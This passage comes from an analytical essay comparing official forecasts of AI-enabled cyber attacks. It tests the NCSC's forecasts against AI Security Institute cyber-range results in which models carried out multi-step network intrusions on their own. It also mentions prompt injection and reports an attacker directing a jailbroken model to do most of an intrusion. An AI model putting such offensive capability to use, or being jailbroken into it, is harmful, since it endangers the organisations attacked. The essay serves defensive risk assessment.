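| What about advanced uses? | Unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Highly likely that China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 |

The overall judgement appears to weaken from "almost certainly" to "highly likely", although the evidence of AI's abilities grew in the meantime. This is probably because the claims differ, since attackers can work faster without carrying out more attacks. The language on infrastructure has become stronger. In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Five months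 later the agency said that AI-powered ransomware attacks on infrastructure were "highly likely" by 2028.

The NCSC's incident figures do not yet show the predicted growth. In the year to August 2026 it supported victims in 337 incidents and rated 80 of them nationally significant, according to Constantin. In the previous year's review the figures were 429 and 204. The fall doesn't prove attacks became rarer, because the agency may have changed how it rates incidents, and it sees only what victims report or its own systems detect. But if threats do become more frequent and intense, as forecast, such figures should eventually rise.

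### Subjects the assessments leave out

An agency can rank only the threats it chooses to examine. The 2024 assessment excluded threats to AI tools and the risks of building them into other systems, so attacks that manipulate a model could not appear in the ranking. The NCSC included these attacks in 2025 but left out "wider threat enabled by AI, such as influence operations". The 2025 assessment therefore did not cover false videos meant to mislead voters, or the signed records and watermarks that might help people recognise them.

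| Assessment | Attacks on authentication | Synthetic content | Manipulation of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | First, as part of social engineering | Only as a means of deceiving victims of an intrusion | Excluded |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Included, but behind software flaws | Influence operations excluded | Included: attackers will almost certainly exploit AI systems |
| ENISA, September 2026 | Covered under fraud, impersonation and unauthorised access | Belongs mainly in the chapter on foreign information manipulation | No chapter of its own |

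The 2025 assessment lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the techniques that can already give attackers access to wider systems, but it does not rank them against phishing or software flaws. It uses "almost certainly" for the chance that attackers will exploit AI systems at all, so the phrase doesn't show that prompt injection is a bigger threat than one the agency calls "highly likely".

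ENISA has a broader remit and gives foreign information manipulation its own chapter, where synthetic content can rank as a threat even if no one has broken into a system. But the agency counts recorded incidents, which undercounts prompt injection because victims often don't notice it.

The other official sources mostly treat AI as a tool for breaking into systems. The Five Eyes statement concerns cyber risk to businesses and governments, and the agencies observe that AI is already making intrusions more efficient. CERT-EU mentions voice cloning and deepfakes of officials, but as parts of attackers' campaigns. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that the NCSC's annual review forecasts more efficient and larger-scale attacks, including social engineering, so the forecast also covers attacks on authentication.

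The exclusions follow sensible divisions of work. The NCSC is responsible for cyber security, while police forces deal with most fraud and other parts of government deal with foreign propaganda. The absence of a subject does not necessarily mean that an agency considers it unimportant. Provenance ranks low in these documents partly because few of the agencies that wrote them were responsible for ranking it.

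### Testing the forecast of "unlikely to 2027"

The NCSC's 2025 assessment contains one judgement specific enough to check, that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" is unlikely in the period to 2027. The NCSC expected that skilled people would still need to be involved.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has since produced strong evidence on this. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. But the network was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a way in.

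AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger controls and no planted route. The NCSC reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results for three OpenAI models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

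| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that solved this network only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

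The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

The NCSC's 2025 forecast was wrong if "development" means that an AI system becomes able to carry out such an attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI says the models can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. That is very close to what the NCSC had called unlikely, and it happened before 2027.

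If the forecast was about what attackers would do in practice, the test can't show whether it was right. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test is better evidence of how well they move through a network than of how well they get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

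A 2025 case fits the NCSC's expectation better. CERT-EU mentions a reportedly China-linked attacker who directed a jailbroken AI model. Anthropic, which developed the model, estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions.

Tests by Irregular also suggest that the models have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty tier. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra may do better, and AISI describes its own result as a lower bound.

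One failed forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Of every 100 events that the NCSC calls unlikely, between 25 and 35 should happen, and if none did, the agency would be using the word wrongly. If an event happened that the NCSC had called unlikely (about 30%) and a rival analyst had called likely (65%), the outcome would favour the rival by only about two to one. The NCSC also warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

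The speed of the change is more worrying than the forecast's error. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a week after the NCSC published its annual review, so a forecast that runs to 2028 may need revising long before then.

### Should AI-driven intrusion come first?

The NCSC's recent emphasis raises the question of whether cloned voices, false pictures and hijacked assistants are the wrong priority. If AI can find a flaw that lets an attacker into a system without logging in, the attacker doesn't need to deceive anyone, and protecting the login with a passkey won't stop the attack.

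Recent discoveries support this argument. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to release security updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites. According to ABC News, the flaws could in theory have let attackers take control of a web server without a password. Horne said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

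Although discovered flaws have surged, Martin reports that experts have not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Most successful attacks in the NCSC's review still used familiar methods. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. Phishing and the misuse of valid accounts both let attackers get past an authentication check without breaking it.

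One of 2025's largest campaigns relied on persuasion. CERT-EU says a group called UNC6040 telephoned employees at more than 90 organisations and tricked them into authorising malicious applications in Salesforce, a system for managing customer records. The employees were allowed to log in and connect applications, so installing security fixes faster would not have stopped the attacks.

Software flaws may also be easier to solve in the long run than voice impersonation, since no update can stop every employee from being fooled by a familiar voice. A developer can fix a software flaw once and send the update to every customer, and AI helps to find flaws before attackers do. Project DROMOS, the British government's own AI search of its networks, found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they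 control the systems and can change them, but only if they invest in using that advantage.

The ranking of threats therefore depends on what an organisation has to lose and how attackers can reach it. A water company whose old control software is connected to the internet should secure that software first. The clerk's firm is more exposed through its payment rules and its assistant's permissions. Neither can safely ignore the other's problem, because an attacker who steals a valid login may still need a software flaw to go further, and one who breaks in through a flaw will usually look for passwords.

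### Secret evidence and institutional interests

The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Outsiders can't tell how much a judgement relies on the classified intelligence, or whether that intelligence would convince them. An agency may still be right to use it, because foreign intelligence services try to leave no public trace of their operations, and an assessment based only on open sources would underestimate the threat they pose. The agency's access to this intelligence is a reason to give its judgements some weight, but less than a test that AISI has described in a public technical report.

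Agencies also have a reason to emphasise threats they receive money to counter. The NCSC's annual review announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. That incentive explains only part of the NCSC's message, because Horne put much of the blame on organisations that run outdated systems to save money, and those organisations would pay for most of the remedy themselves.

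Agencies could answer both objections better by publishing a record of how their earlier forecasts turned out. The yardstick makes this possible because anyone can compare the stated ranges with the share of predicted events that happened. But few of the judgements are precise enough to score. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain the phrase "almost certainly", but none specifies how large an effect would count as a success.
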